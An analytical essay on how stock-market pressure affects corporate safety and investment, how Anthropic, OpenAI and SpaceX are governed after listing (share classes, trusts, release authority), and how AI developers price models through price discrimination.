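Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, emailed a questionnaire to 3,174 finance executives and distributed paper copies at a conference. They received answers from 401 companies, most of them listed. Of the executives who responded, 78% said they would give up economic value for smooth profits. Most also said they would avoid starting a worthwhile project if it meant missing the current quarter's forecast. The executives cared mainly about the share price and their own careers, and much less about loan conditions or bonuses. They were more willing to change how they ran the business than to adjust the accounts, perhaps because the recent Enron scandal had made accounting tricks look like fraud.

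A survey cannot measure how much value companies lose. Only about one in ten of those approached replied, and executives may not do what they say. The sacrifices they had in mind were small or moderate, and many thought them better than the turmoil caused by a missed forecast. In a later article, *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, the same three researchers conclude that companies lose more value by chasing targets than investors lost in the high-profile frauds of the time, but questionnaire responses are weak evidence for a total of that kind.

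In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) used injury records to test whether pressure to meet earnings forecasts makes workplaces less safe. They matched the records that American workplaces filed with the federal safety regulator between 2002 and 2011 to the parent companies' financial results, for a total of more than 35,000 yearly observations from 868 companies. They singled out companies that met analysts' forecasts exactly or beat them by no more than two cents a share, reasoning that many of these had strained to do so.

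Companies that just met their earnings forecasts had a median injury rate of 4.24 per 100 employees, compared with 3.69 at other companies, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. After allowing for other differences between the companies, Caskey and Ozel estimate that the rate was 5% to 15% higher. Among the companies that just met their forecasts, injuries were more common where output per worker was higher or discretionary spending had fallen, which suggests that employees were rushed and that companies spent less on training and supervision.

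The link between forecasts and injuries was weaker in industries with strong unions, in states where injuries raise a company's insurance costs more steeply, and at companies that depend on government contracts, which they can lose over a poor safety record. In all three cases, injuries were more expensive for the company. The study does not prove that managers knowingly traded safety for profit. For example, a late rush of orders could help a company narrowly meet its forecast and also cause more injuries, whatever its managers intended.

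Other researchers have found the same pattern with pollution and illegal underpayment. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Thomas and colleagues (2022) found that American companies released 15% more toxic substances when they were close to their forecasts than when they missed or beat them by a wide margin. Raghunandan (2021) found that companies that just met forecasts were nearly 14% more likely to underpay their workers illegally, for instance by denying them overtime pay.

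By contrast, *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports fewer injuries at companies followed by more analysts. The difference is largest where a company's internal controls are weak and unions are rare, and managers with more analysts on their quarterly calls talk about safety more often. Both findings can be true, because analysts put pressure on managers to meet forecasts but also ask them awkward questions. However, analysts can easily compare accident rates, while AI developers publish no equally simple measure of how dangerous a model is.

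### Listed companies and private ones

If stock-market pressure makes companies behave worse, private companies should behave better than listed ones. Shive and Forster (2019) tested this in *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms*, using American environmental records from 2007 to 2016. Independent private companies emitted about a third of a standard deviation less greenhouse gas than comparable listed companies, and they were less likely to incur penalties from the environmental regulator. But private companies owned by investment firms polluted about as much as listed ones.

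Before they list, AI developers are more like the investor-backed group, since venture funds and technology companies have put tens of billions of dollars into them. On this evidence, a listing might change little, because the pressure begins with the first outside investors. But the comparison is shaky. Investor-backed companies made up only about 2% of the sample, so the study could have missed a real difference. Buyout firms also usually control the companies they own, whereas venture investors usually do not. Some of the cleaner independent companies were energy cooperatives, whose customers own them and may have had their own reasons to want less pollution.

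Shive and Forster found that listed companies whose share prices reacted more strongly to profit news had higher emissions, as Stein's model would predict. Companies with larger boards and more mutual-fund shareholders had lower emissions, so some investors may restrain managers.

Asker and colleagues made a similar comparison for investment. They paired listed and private American companies of similar size in the same industry, using data from 2001 to 2011. Each year the private companies invested the equivalent of 6.8% of their total assets in buildings, equipment and other fixed assets, compared with 3.7% for the listed companies. When sales grew faster, the private companies raised their investment about 4.4 times as much as the listed ones did. This second gap was larger in industries where share prices react strongly to profit news, and it disappeared where they do not react at all.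 That pattern is good evidence for short-termism, because other explanations, such as lazy managers at listed companies, do not predict it.

But these results are weak evidence about trillion-dollar companies. About 71% of the listed companies in the matched sample came from the smallest tenth of the stock market. In the largest tenth, investment responded to sales growth even more strongly than at the private companies. The data also left out research and development, the investment that matters most at an AI developer.

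Feldman, Kawano and colleagues (2021), in *Investment differences between public and private firms*, used tax returns from a representative sample of all American corporations. Listed and private companies invested similar amounts in physical capital, but listed companies spent roughly 50% more on research relative to their assets. Shareholder pressure over profits reduced this lead without eliminating it. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Public and Private Firms Invest Differently?* (2018), three of the researchers add that research's share of a company's investment budget rises by 17 percentage points after its IPO. They concede that companies may list because they are already planning more research. Even so, this is the best evidence that critics exaggerate short-termism, and Asker and colleagues cite other work that supports this view. Gilje and Taillard (2013) found that listed natural-gas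 producers respond more to gas prices than private ones do, and Bharath, Dittmar and Sivadasan (2014) found no gains in productivity when manufacturers left the stock market.

Heavy research spending fits Stein's model because companies list it separately in their accounts, where investors can see it. But it offers little reassurance about safety, because an AI developer that spends more on research will probably have stronger AI models sooner, and the published total does not show how much was spent on testing them.

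A larger budget doesn't guarantee more original research either. Companies often list just after a breakthrough, so their later work may look disappointing because breakthroughs are rare. To avoid this problem, *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) compares companies that completed an IPO with companies that filed for one and then withdrew. It uses changes in the Nasdaq index during the two months after filing to make the comparison closer to a random experiment, because a falling market makes companies more likely to withdraw, whatever the quality of their research. The sample covered filings between 1985 and 2003 (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2013).

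After listing, companies produced as many patents as before, but other inventors cited them about 40% less. Skilled inventors left, and the work of those who stayed became less influential. The companies partly made up for this by hiring new inventors and buying other firms, and bought patents made up almost a third of their total over the next five years. Bernstein found some evidence that managers worried about their careers choose safer projects. Another possible explanation is that new capital lets a company concentrate on selling what it has already invented. Patents are a poor guide to AI research, but the departures are relevant to Anthropic, whose staff will soon be able to sell their shares.

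### Etsy's lost certificate

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, gave up a social commitment after pressure from a shareholder. Since 2012 it had been a certified B Corp, a status that the non-profit B Lab grants to companies that meet its social and environmental standards. It listed in April 2015 at $16 a share. Quartz reported that supporters hoped Etsy's success would attract investors to other socially responsible companies.

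Etsy's costs rose and its sales growth slowed. In March 2017, its shares were trading 37% below the offer price (Market Realist, *Etsy in 2017*, 2018). That month, the investment fund Black-and-White Capital wrote to the board to complain about Etsy's management and governance. The fund objected, among other things, that operating expenses consumed nearly a quarter of revenue (Technical.ly, 2017). On 2 May, it publicly called on Etsy to consider selling itself. The same day, Etsy reported a quarterly loss of $421,000 and announced that Josh Silverman, a director, would replace Chad Dickerson as chief executive (Fortune, *E-commerce Site Etsy Names New CEO as Shares Plummet 14%*, 2017). Layoffs followed, and later that year Silverman announced that Etsy would give up its B Corp status.

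Silverman cited a real legal obstacle. To keep the certificate, Etsy would have had to convert from an ordinary company to a benefit corporation, which he called "a complicated, and untested process" for companies that had already listed (EcommerceBytes, *Etsy Gives Up B Corp Status to Maintain Corporate Structure*). The fund also had commercial complaints, including faults in Etsy's search algorithm that it blamed for slower growth, according to Fortune (2017). An investor with no objection to Etsy's social aims could have wanted a new chief executive for those reasons.

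Still, a board under less pressure would plausibly have tried the conversion. Black-and-White Capital owned only 2% of the shares, but the price had fallen far enough to make other shareholders receptive, and Etsy had no founder or trust with enough votes to ignore them. Unlike Etsy, Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation when it listed and has a trust that elects most of its directors. Neither difference would protect it from the other effects of a 37% fall in its share price.

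### Does rivalry alone explain the pressure?

AI developers compete fiercely whether or not they are listed. A developer that holds back a finished model may lose customers to a rival within weeks, and it still has to pay for the computing capacity it has ordered. A sceptic could reasonably say that the stock market adds nothing to this pressure.

Coal mining is a useful test because coal companies sell nearly the same product and use similar technology. *Production and Externalities* (Chen and Wittry, 2026) uses records that every American coal mine filed over 40 years. When a mine's owner moved from private to public ownership, the mine's output rose by 11% and its safety violations by 33%, or about 20% more violations per tonne. Both increases began in the year of the change and persisted. The paper found no sign that the mines had expanded or become more efficient, so the companies seem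 to have worked the same mines harder. Competition alone is a poor explanation for the increases, because a listing does not change how many competitors a mine has.

Chen and Wittry's explanation also differs from Stein's. In their model, shareholders who each own a small part of a company have little reason to watch its managers closely, so the company relies on performance bonuses instead. The bonuses discourage laziness but encourage managers to skip maintenance and safety checks. Consistent with the model, the increases were concentrated in companies whose ownership became most dispersed and in those that used bonuses more.

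A second test came from a political decision in the mid-2010s, when the governments of California and Norway made two large public investment funds sell their shares in companies that mine coal for power stations. Both funds were known for watching managers closely. Output and violations then rose at those companies, but not at companies that mine coal for steelmaking, which the orders did not cover. The power-station coal companies also raised the profit targets for managers' bonuses. Investors who sell their shares in an AI developer because they think it is careless could unintentionally have the same effect.

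Chen and Wittry found smaller increases at companies with a committed large shareholder or an independent board, and where unions or safety enforcement were strong. This agrees with Caskey and Ozel's findings on unions and insurance costs, and suggests that shareholder pressure does the most harm where no one else can object.

The coal results show that a listing can add to the pressure of competition, but not how much it would add in AI, where competition may already be so intense that a listing makes little difference. The two pressures can also reinforce each other. In June 2026, SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* described a scenario in which OpenAI releases a more powerful model first and analysts call Anthropic slow and too safe. Anthropic would lose customers even if it were private. If it were listed, it could also lose a tenth of its market value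 on the same day, which would make its staff poorer and its next purchase of computing more expensive. SAN also considered the opposite possibility, that investors would pay extra for a developer they thought safe. In Stein's terms, k would then be positive for safety as well as for revenue. But investors can only reward safety they can observe, so this would favour visible precautions over hidden ones.

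Private developers also face these pressures. OpenAI has outside investors to satisfy, and its staff own shares. But a private company negotiates its valuation only a few times a year, with investors who can ask to see its plans. Stein suggests that such well-informed investors reduce the need to impress the market with good short-term results. Google's advertising profits mean that it seldom needs new capital, which should make its managers less sensitive to the share price. But Stein warns that a research unit can be underfunded when it shares a company with a mature business, because investors expect steady profits from the whole company.

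Managers may care most about the share price before a listing, when the company is about to sell a large number of shares and early investors are waiting to see what their stakes are worth. This makes it difficult to measure the effect of stock-market pressure by comparing Anthropic with OpenAI. If the two make similar choices about safety in 2027, the reason might be rivalry or OpenAI's own plan to list that year.

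## Who can overrule shareholders at a listed AI developer?

Public shareholders cannot outvote the people who control Anthropic or SpaceX, and the same would be true at OpenAI if it listed with its present structure. At Anthropic, seven founders hold a majority of the ordinary votes and a trust elects most of the directors. A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's whole board, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX through shares with extra votes. These arrangements make it hard for investors to force a developer to drop a safety restriction, but they do much less to stop the people in charge from dropping it themselves.

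### What the law asks of directors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, as is the company that runs OpenAI's business. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated public purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

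Directors of an ordinary company can also spend heavily on safety if they can argue that it serves shareholders in the long run. Courts may overrule them if they openly put another aim first. In 2010 a Delaware judge struck down a takeover defence at Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, because its controlling owners had justified it as protecting the site's community spirit from eBay, a minority shareholder. Directors of a public benefit corporation can make that kind of argument openly.

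However, the law does not fix how much weight each interest should get. A court will uphold how directors balance these interests if they informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and did not choose something that nobody of sound judgment would approve. Suppose one board delays a model for six weeks of extra tests and gives up $1 billion in sales, while another board with the same evidence releases its model on time. Both boards would probably win in court, so the law allows directors to forgo profit but rarely compels them to.

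Only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth $20 million if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $20 million would buy about 241,000 shares, which many investment funds could afford. Members of the public harmed by a model cannot sue over this duty, though they may have other legal claims.

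The company must also report to shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years. Delaware does not require an outside auditor, and Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) is the company's own assessment. A company can give up its benefit corporation status by an ordinary majority vote, unless its charter requires a larger one. CNBC reported in 2025 that Musk's xAI, which began as a benefit corporation in Nevada, had dropped the status by May 2024.

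*AI Governance*, an essay by the investment firm Variant, observes that a company can easily act on its mission when doing so is also profitable. Its example is Anthropic's call, before the listing, for the world to be able to slow AI development. A slowdown would also have kept competitors from catching up while Anthropic was ahead. The legal form matters most when safety costs the company money, but it leaves that choice to the directors, so who elects them matters more than the duty itself.

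### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic separates the right to a share of its profits from the right to vote. The public can buy only Class A.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
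| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that Class A holders will generally be unable to affect the result "regardless of how they vote". *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. The seven founders together own between 9% and 13% of the company, depending on the share count, so their voting majority comes almost entirely from Class F. They would keep that majority even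 if they gave away nearly all their other shares, and each has pledged to give away 80%.

Anthropic's founders added supervoting power for the listing. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company's leaders would have extra votes for the first time, and that they wanted to be insulated from outside shareholders.

A majority of the remaining founders decides how to vote the Class F share. If no majority agrees, its votes follow the split among Class A holders, so public investors have real influence only when the founders are divided. The share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

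Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic's stock, all of it Class N. They have no general votes, but their contracts give them another kind of influence. According to Zinner, Google could still withhold up to $10 billion of conditional financing after the November sales. Zinner adds that such rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust predates the founders' special share. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company, who would choose a growing share of the board and eventually a majority. The trust now elects four of the seven directors, though one of those seats needs additional approval. It had four members when Anthropic filed its prospectus: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, head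 of a national-security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. They choose new trustees by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating and governance committee. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the rule that this committee be independent. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. Amodei, a founder, therefore hears about new trustees before they are chosen.

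### How the founders and employees can overrule the trust

In 2023 Anthropic gave its investors a way to remove the power of its Long-Term Benefit Trust: a large enough majority of shareholders could amend the trust's terms without the trustees' consent (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). According to the same source, the required majority would increase over time because the need for commitment would grow as the technology became more powerful. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, call the shareholders' power to amend the trust a "kill switch".

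The provision was hard for outsiders to examine. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, published three weeks before the prospectus, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found nothing in the charter then in force that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. The writer inferred that the override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not yet published.

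Since the listing, the people able to overrule the trust seem to be insiders. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders "with the employees" can do so. This fits the unusual design of Class E, which gives employees votes only on limited matters. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes those matters as specified protections. How hard it is to overrule the trust depends on the majority that employees must provide, which Mowshowitz's summary doesn't give. But if the founders' 50.1% counts in the vote, outside investors cannot reach a majority without them, even together.

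Employees may be a weak check on the founders. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, staff demanded his return, and he was back within days. Anthropic's employees may be more cautious about safety, but most of them own shares or options, so a trust that blocked a profitable release would reduce their wealth.

Enforcing the trust agreement in court is also difficult for outsiders. To bring a case, an investor or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant voting power continuously for a year, and must keep at least that much until the case ends, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). The calculation leaves out the founders' Class F share and any shares that trustees own. Amazon's and Google's non-voting stakes don't count toward the 10%.

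At the offer price, a 10% holding would cost very roughly $70 to $100 billion, depending on the share count. A holding that size equals between three-quarters and all of the stock Anthropic sold to the public. Nobody who first bought in the offering can qualify before November 2027. The trustees, Anthropic and the founders' company can each enforce the agreement without meeting the 10% test, but an ordinary investor who thinks all three are ignoring the agreement has to rely on one of them to sue. This limit on who can sue does not apply to other shareholder claims, such as those over misleading statements.

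### Who decides on a takeover, a delay or a disputed release

If a rival offered twice the market price for Anthropic, either the trust's directors or the founders could block the merger, because it would need the approval of the board and then of a majority of the votes. An ordinary company's directors must seek the best price once they decide to sell control, but Anthropic's could reject a higher bid because they thought the buyer careless.

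The bidder could instead buy shares directly from investors. Class N shares generally become Class A when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them, so the bidder could gain votes that Amazon and Google do not have. But even if it bought every Class A and Class N share, it would have only 49.9% of the general vote, and the trust, whose share has no expiry date, would still elect four directors. Once the founders' share lapses, the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would slow any attempt to replace it.

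Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not need shareholders' permission to hold back a model. Before each release, a team at Anthropic studies whether the model could help cyberattackers, and the company may respond by delaying the release, restricting access or withholding the model from general use. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing the risks of stronger models, he and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and the resulting plans are acceptable.

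Shareholders who objected could vote against three of the directors, but the founders would outvote them. They could sue over how the directors balanced the interests involved, but would probably lose if the directors had considered the matter properly. Their most effective response would be to sell their shares. The resulting fall in price would put pressure on management but would not reverse the decision.

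The board could reverse it, however, or dismiss Amodei. The trust's four directors would have enough votes to do either if they agreed. But in early October one of their seats was vacant, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie in most cases, so the trust's directors could not have counted on winning a dispute with management even if they all agreed.

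Anthropic's trust usually cannot directly veto a release it opposes. Anthropic expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), relaying The Wall Street Journal, states that the trust can stop company decisions, but this is true only in some cases.

Sharma reports that Anthropic's board and the trust must both explicitly approve the risk report when the company wants to proceed mainly because other developers' systems already pose similar risks and its own model would add relatively little. A developer is most likely to use this argument when a competitor has just released something similar, which is also when it would lose the most customers by delaying. The board and the trust can therefore each veto some of the hardest decisions, but only if management acknowledges that it is relying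 on this argument. Anthropic also wrote the policy and can change it.

In other cases the trustees can give advice or replace directors. New directors could order Amodei to stop the release, or replace him with someone who would. The model could easily be released before then, although Anthropic could still withdraw it if it ran on computers the company controlled. If the dispute became serious enough, the founders and employees could try to overrule the trust. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who had seen no explicit rule requiring management to defer to the board on releases.

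The trust could more easily support a cautious chief executive than stop an impatient one. In either case, its main power is to appoint directors, so its influence depends on choosing good ones long before a dispute begins.

### Could Anthropic afford to stop?

A right to delay a model is of little use if the delay would bankrupt the company. Sharma, a specialist in AI standards, proposes that boards test their safety commitments in three ways.

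Someone must have clear authority to pause a release. The rules should specify what evidence triggers a pause, what must change before work resumes and who can override the pause. Anyone who overrides it should record the reasons before the release, so that the chief executive cannot "proceed first and explain later". Anthropic names who decides, but Sharma still asks how management, the board and the trust would settle a disagreement.

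Second, the company must have enough money to sustain the pause. Sharma suggests that, before the board approves a launch, the finance chief work out how a 90-day delay would affect the company, including its computing bills, promises to customers, forecasts to investors and staff pay. Anthropic could afford such a delay now. Its cash at the end of September and the proceeds of the November sales came to about $264 billion. Losing a whole quarter's revenue, about $17 billion, would use up only 6% of that. The delay would cost much less, because customers would keep paying for existing models.

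This margin will shrink if revenue does not keep up with the bills for computing Anthropic has already ordered. A pause could also make it harder to obtain the rest of Google's financing, if that still depends on revenue. The test is therefore worth repeating before each large computing purchase, while the board can still keep enough money to wait.

Third, managers who bypass the rules must face consequences. This is probably the weakest of the three parts in Anthropic's arrangements. Sharma recommends that breaches go immediately to a board committee, with a plan to correct the problem and clear penalties. Anthropic has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. But a committee can punish a breach only if it learns of it, and Sharma asks who makes sure that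 the required approvals come before a release.

### OpenAI's foundation and Musk's SpaceX

OpenAI's non-profit parent has more explicit power over releases than Anthropic's trust does. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove every director, under an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds.

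Day-to-day authority at OpenAI is much the same as at Anthropic. An internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and Altman or a designated substitute decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can intervene afterwards if it is willing to oppose management.

Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the business's board. The tax-law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it was hard for them "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". To reduce this conflict of interest, OpenAI keeps the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, off the business's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the business's board meetings but cannot vote.

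By Sharma's test, OpenAI does better than Anthropic on authority but worse on money, because it depends more on new funding. A listing could also put that authority under pressure. Harvard law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that if the structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, OpenAI might ask the state attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement. The attorneys general are an unusual outside check because they answer to voters instead of investors. Anthropic's founders and trustees face no equivalent check because Anthropic did not begin as a non-profit.

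SpaceX has no trust or foundation that elects its directors. Before its merger with xAI, filings with the US communications regulator showed that Musk held about 42% of the shares and 79% of the votes. The merger and the June offering have since changed those proportions, but SpaceX still has a class of shares with extra votes. Other shareholders could not outvote Musk if he wanted to delay an xAI model for safety reasons or release one that his staff thought dangerous.

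Founder control of this kind has become common. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares, according to figures from finance professor Jay Ritter cited by Lichtenberg. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class have lagged by 2.4 points. These figures help explain why investors accept founder control, but they do not show that it improves results, because stronger companies may be better able to demand such terms.

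### Protection for safety or power without accountability?

Supporters of Anthropic's structure can point to Etsy, where an investor with only 2% of the shares helped replace the chief executive. A similar investor at Anthropic could complain publicly but could not win a vote. Shareholders cannot remove the founders for keeping an expensive safety restriction.

Fried and Reiter are more worried about people who can override investors but answer to nobody. They know of only one company that tried this arrangement before OpenAI and Anthropic. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The two sides settled their disputes privately for about two decades.

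In July 2021 the directors of Ben & Jerry's announced, against the wishes of its owner, Unilever, that they would not renew the licence of the company selling the ice cream in Israel. Lawsuits and boycotts followed, and several American states sold their Unilever securities. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream. The directors had harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted.

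Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Altman, after which most of the directors left and several safety-minded researchers eventually followed. They attribute the attempt at least partly to the directors' view of OpenAI's safety mission. An independent review concluded that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. If the review was right, the episode is weak evidence of what happens when directors put safety first. But it still shows that a legal right to dismiss a chief executive may be useless when staff and investors refuse to accept the decision.

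For Anthropic, a trust that does too little seems the greater risk. The trustees do not manage the company, they can veto only certain releases, and the founders and employees can overrule them. Fried and Reiter accept that such a kill switch makes trustees less able to protect the public, but in May 2026 they thought it protected investors in return. If only the founders and employees can now use it, public shareholders have lost much of that protection, while the trust is as vulnerable to being overruled as before.

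The founders' power has some limits. At least four of the seven must agree before they can use their special votes, and the trust's directors can dismiss any of them from a management post. But these checks depend on a small group of people who often know one another. The founders helped select the first trustees, and the trustees have chosen their own successors ever since. Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

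The founders also have a strong financial interest in the share price. At the offer price, each founder's 240 million Class A shares were worth about $20 billion. Under their pledges, most of this should eventually go to charity, but a founder may still want the shares to rise in order to fund good causes. Extra votes protect the founders from dismissal by shareholders but do not remove this motive, so the structure is more useful for protecting safety decisions they already favour than for getting them to make others.

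Public shareholders would be an unreliable replacement for the founders, since they too gain from higher revenue and many know little about the risks of a particular model. A trust would be a better check if it had explicit authority over dangerous releases and the founders and employees could not overrule it. Even that would not protect Anthropic from competition. Fried and Reiter warn that companies without safeguards will rush to take the business that a company with them gives up. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will adopt most of its own proposals for slowing AI development only if the rest of the industry does too.

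## When does it pay to charge users different prices for the same model?

An AI developer needs revenue to pay for computing, whoever controls it, and charging everyone the same price seldom brings in the most. A model may save a bank thousands of dollars a month but be worth only $50 to a student. If the developer charges both of them $50, it gives up most of what the bank would pay, but if it charges much more, it loses the student. Charging them different prices pays if the developer has some market power, can separate the two kinds of buyer, and can stop the student from reselling to the bank.

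### Individual prices, group prices and menus

Price discrimination means charging buyers different prices for the same or nearly the same product for reasons other than cost. In *Price Discrimination*, Varian (1987) adopted a test from the economist George Stigler: a seller discriminates if it sells similar goods at different multiples of marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. Suppose a fast AI service costs $4 per million tokens to run and sells for $10, while a slow one costs $1 and sells for $2.50. Both sell for two and a half times their cost, so the seller is not discriminating. If the fast service cost $1.20 to run, the same prices would be discriminatory.

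Economists distinguish three kinds of price discrimination. In first-degree discrimination, the seller charges each buyer the most that buyer would pay. Negotiated contracts with large customers come closest to this, but the seller has to know a great deal about each buyer. *Cold-Start Pricing of LLM Services under Two-Sided Learning* (2026) models how an AI provider might learn what buyers would pay. Each price the provider posts brings in revenue and also tests whether the buyer values the service at more or less than that price. But new users are still learning what the model is worth to them, so the right price keeps changing.

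With group pricing (third-degree price discrimination), the seller charges different prices to groups it can identify, such as students. The seller needs proof of membership and a rough idea of how each group responds to price. The more price-sensitive group pays less.

With a menu (second-degree price discrimination), everyone sees the same offers, and buyers sort themselves by which one they choose. Examples include quantity discounts and versioning, which means selling better and worse versions of one product. The seller needs to know roughly how many buyers of each kind exist, but not which kind any particular buyer is.

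All three require some market power, because a buyer who can get the same thing elsewhere at cost will not pay more. They also require limits on resale. Varian notes that services are generally hard to resell. Access to a model is easier to resell than a haircut, however, because software can route many people's requests through one cheap account. A usage limit on the cheap plan makes this less worthwhile.

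### An example with 100 firms and 1,000 individuals

Suppose 100 firms each value a model at $1,000 a month and 1,000 individuals each value it at $50. Each customer costs $20 a month to serve. At a single price of $1,000, only the firms buy, and the developer makes a monthly profit of 100 × $980 = $98,000. At a single price of $50, everyone buys, and the profit is 1,100 × $30 = $33,000. If the developer can tell the groups apart, it can charge firms $1,000 and individuals $50, for a profit of $98,000 + $30,000 = $128,000.

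If the developer cannot tell firms from individuals, it could offer a limited version that individuals still value at $50 but firms value at only $300. A firm that buys the limited version for $50 gains $250. Firms will buy the full version only if they gain at least as much from it, so the developer can charge at most $750. It then earns 100 × $730 from firms and 1,000 × $30 from individuals, or $103,000.

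The developer can earn more by making the limited version worse. If firms value it at $100, buying it for $50 leaves them only $50 ahead, so they will pay up to $950 for the full version. Profit rises to $123,000, although the full version has not improved and individuals get nothing extra.

| Pricing | Firms pay | Individuals pay | Developer's profit | Buyers' gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
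| One high price | $1,000 | Do not buy | $98,000 | $0 | $98,000 |
| One low price | $50 | $50 | $33,000 | $95,000 | $128,000 |
| Separate group prices | $1,000 | $50 | $128,000 | $0 | $128,000 |
| Menu, limited version worth $300 to firms | $750 | $50 | $103,000 | $25,000 | $128,000 |
| Menu, limited version worth $100 to firms | $950 | $50 | $123,000 | $5,000 | $128,000 |

If firms valued the limited version at more than $350, the menu would earn less than the single high price, so the developer would do best to sell only to firms.

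### Why sellers damage their own products

McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, describes several companies that seem to have deliberately made a cheap version worse. Sharp sold a DVD player that could play European discs, but the plastic cover of its remote control hid the necessary button. Owners could restore the feature by cutting a hole in the cover. To test a rumour about Federal Express, McAfee also posted next-day and second-day packages from Pasadena to four destinations. Three of the four second-day packages sat in Los Angeles for a day and then completed the trip in one day, so the slower service was not using a slower route.

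A damaged version does not always pay. When both versions cost the same to supply, McAfee found that it depends on this ratio:

(value of limited version − cost) ÷ (value of full version − cost)

Selling both versions is profitable if the limited version's value, as a share of the full version's, is lower for buyers who value the full version more. In the example, this share is 100% for individuals and 29% for firms. If it were 60% for everybody, individuals would pay $30 for the limited version and firms would pay no more than $430 for the full one. Profit would be $51,000, compared with $98,000 from selling to firms alone.

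The best limited version therefore keeps what low payers want and removes what only high payers want. Airlines did this by offering discounts only to travellers who stayed over a Saturday night, a condition that bothered most business travellers but few holidaymakers. A daily message limit on an AI model could work the same way, because it would hardly affect someone who asks a few questions a day but would be too low for a team of programmers.

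Sellers may also accept making the limited version somewhat worse for low payers. In the example, cutting firms' value for the limited version from $300 to $100 earns the developer another $20,000. If the same change also reduces the version's value to individuals, the developer loses $1,100 for each dollar of that reduction, because it must lower both prices by a dollar. The change is still profitable if the limited version loses up to $18 of its $50 value to individuals.

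### Who gains, and who is left out

Whether price discrimination benefits society depends largely on whether it increases the total amount sold. Varian proved in 1985 that it cannot raise welfare otherwise. If a seller replaces one price p₀ with separate prices p₁ and p₂, and each unit costs c, the change in welfare (ΔW) lies between two bounds:

(p₀ − c) × (Δq₁ + Δq₂) ≥ ΔW ≥ (p₁ − c) × Δq₁ + (p₂ − c) × Δq₂

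The terms Δq₁ and Δq₂ are the changes in the amounts sold to each group. If they add up to zero or less, the left-hand side cannot be positive, so welfare cannot rise.

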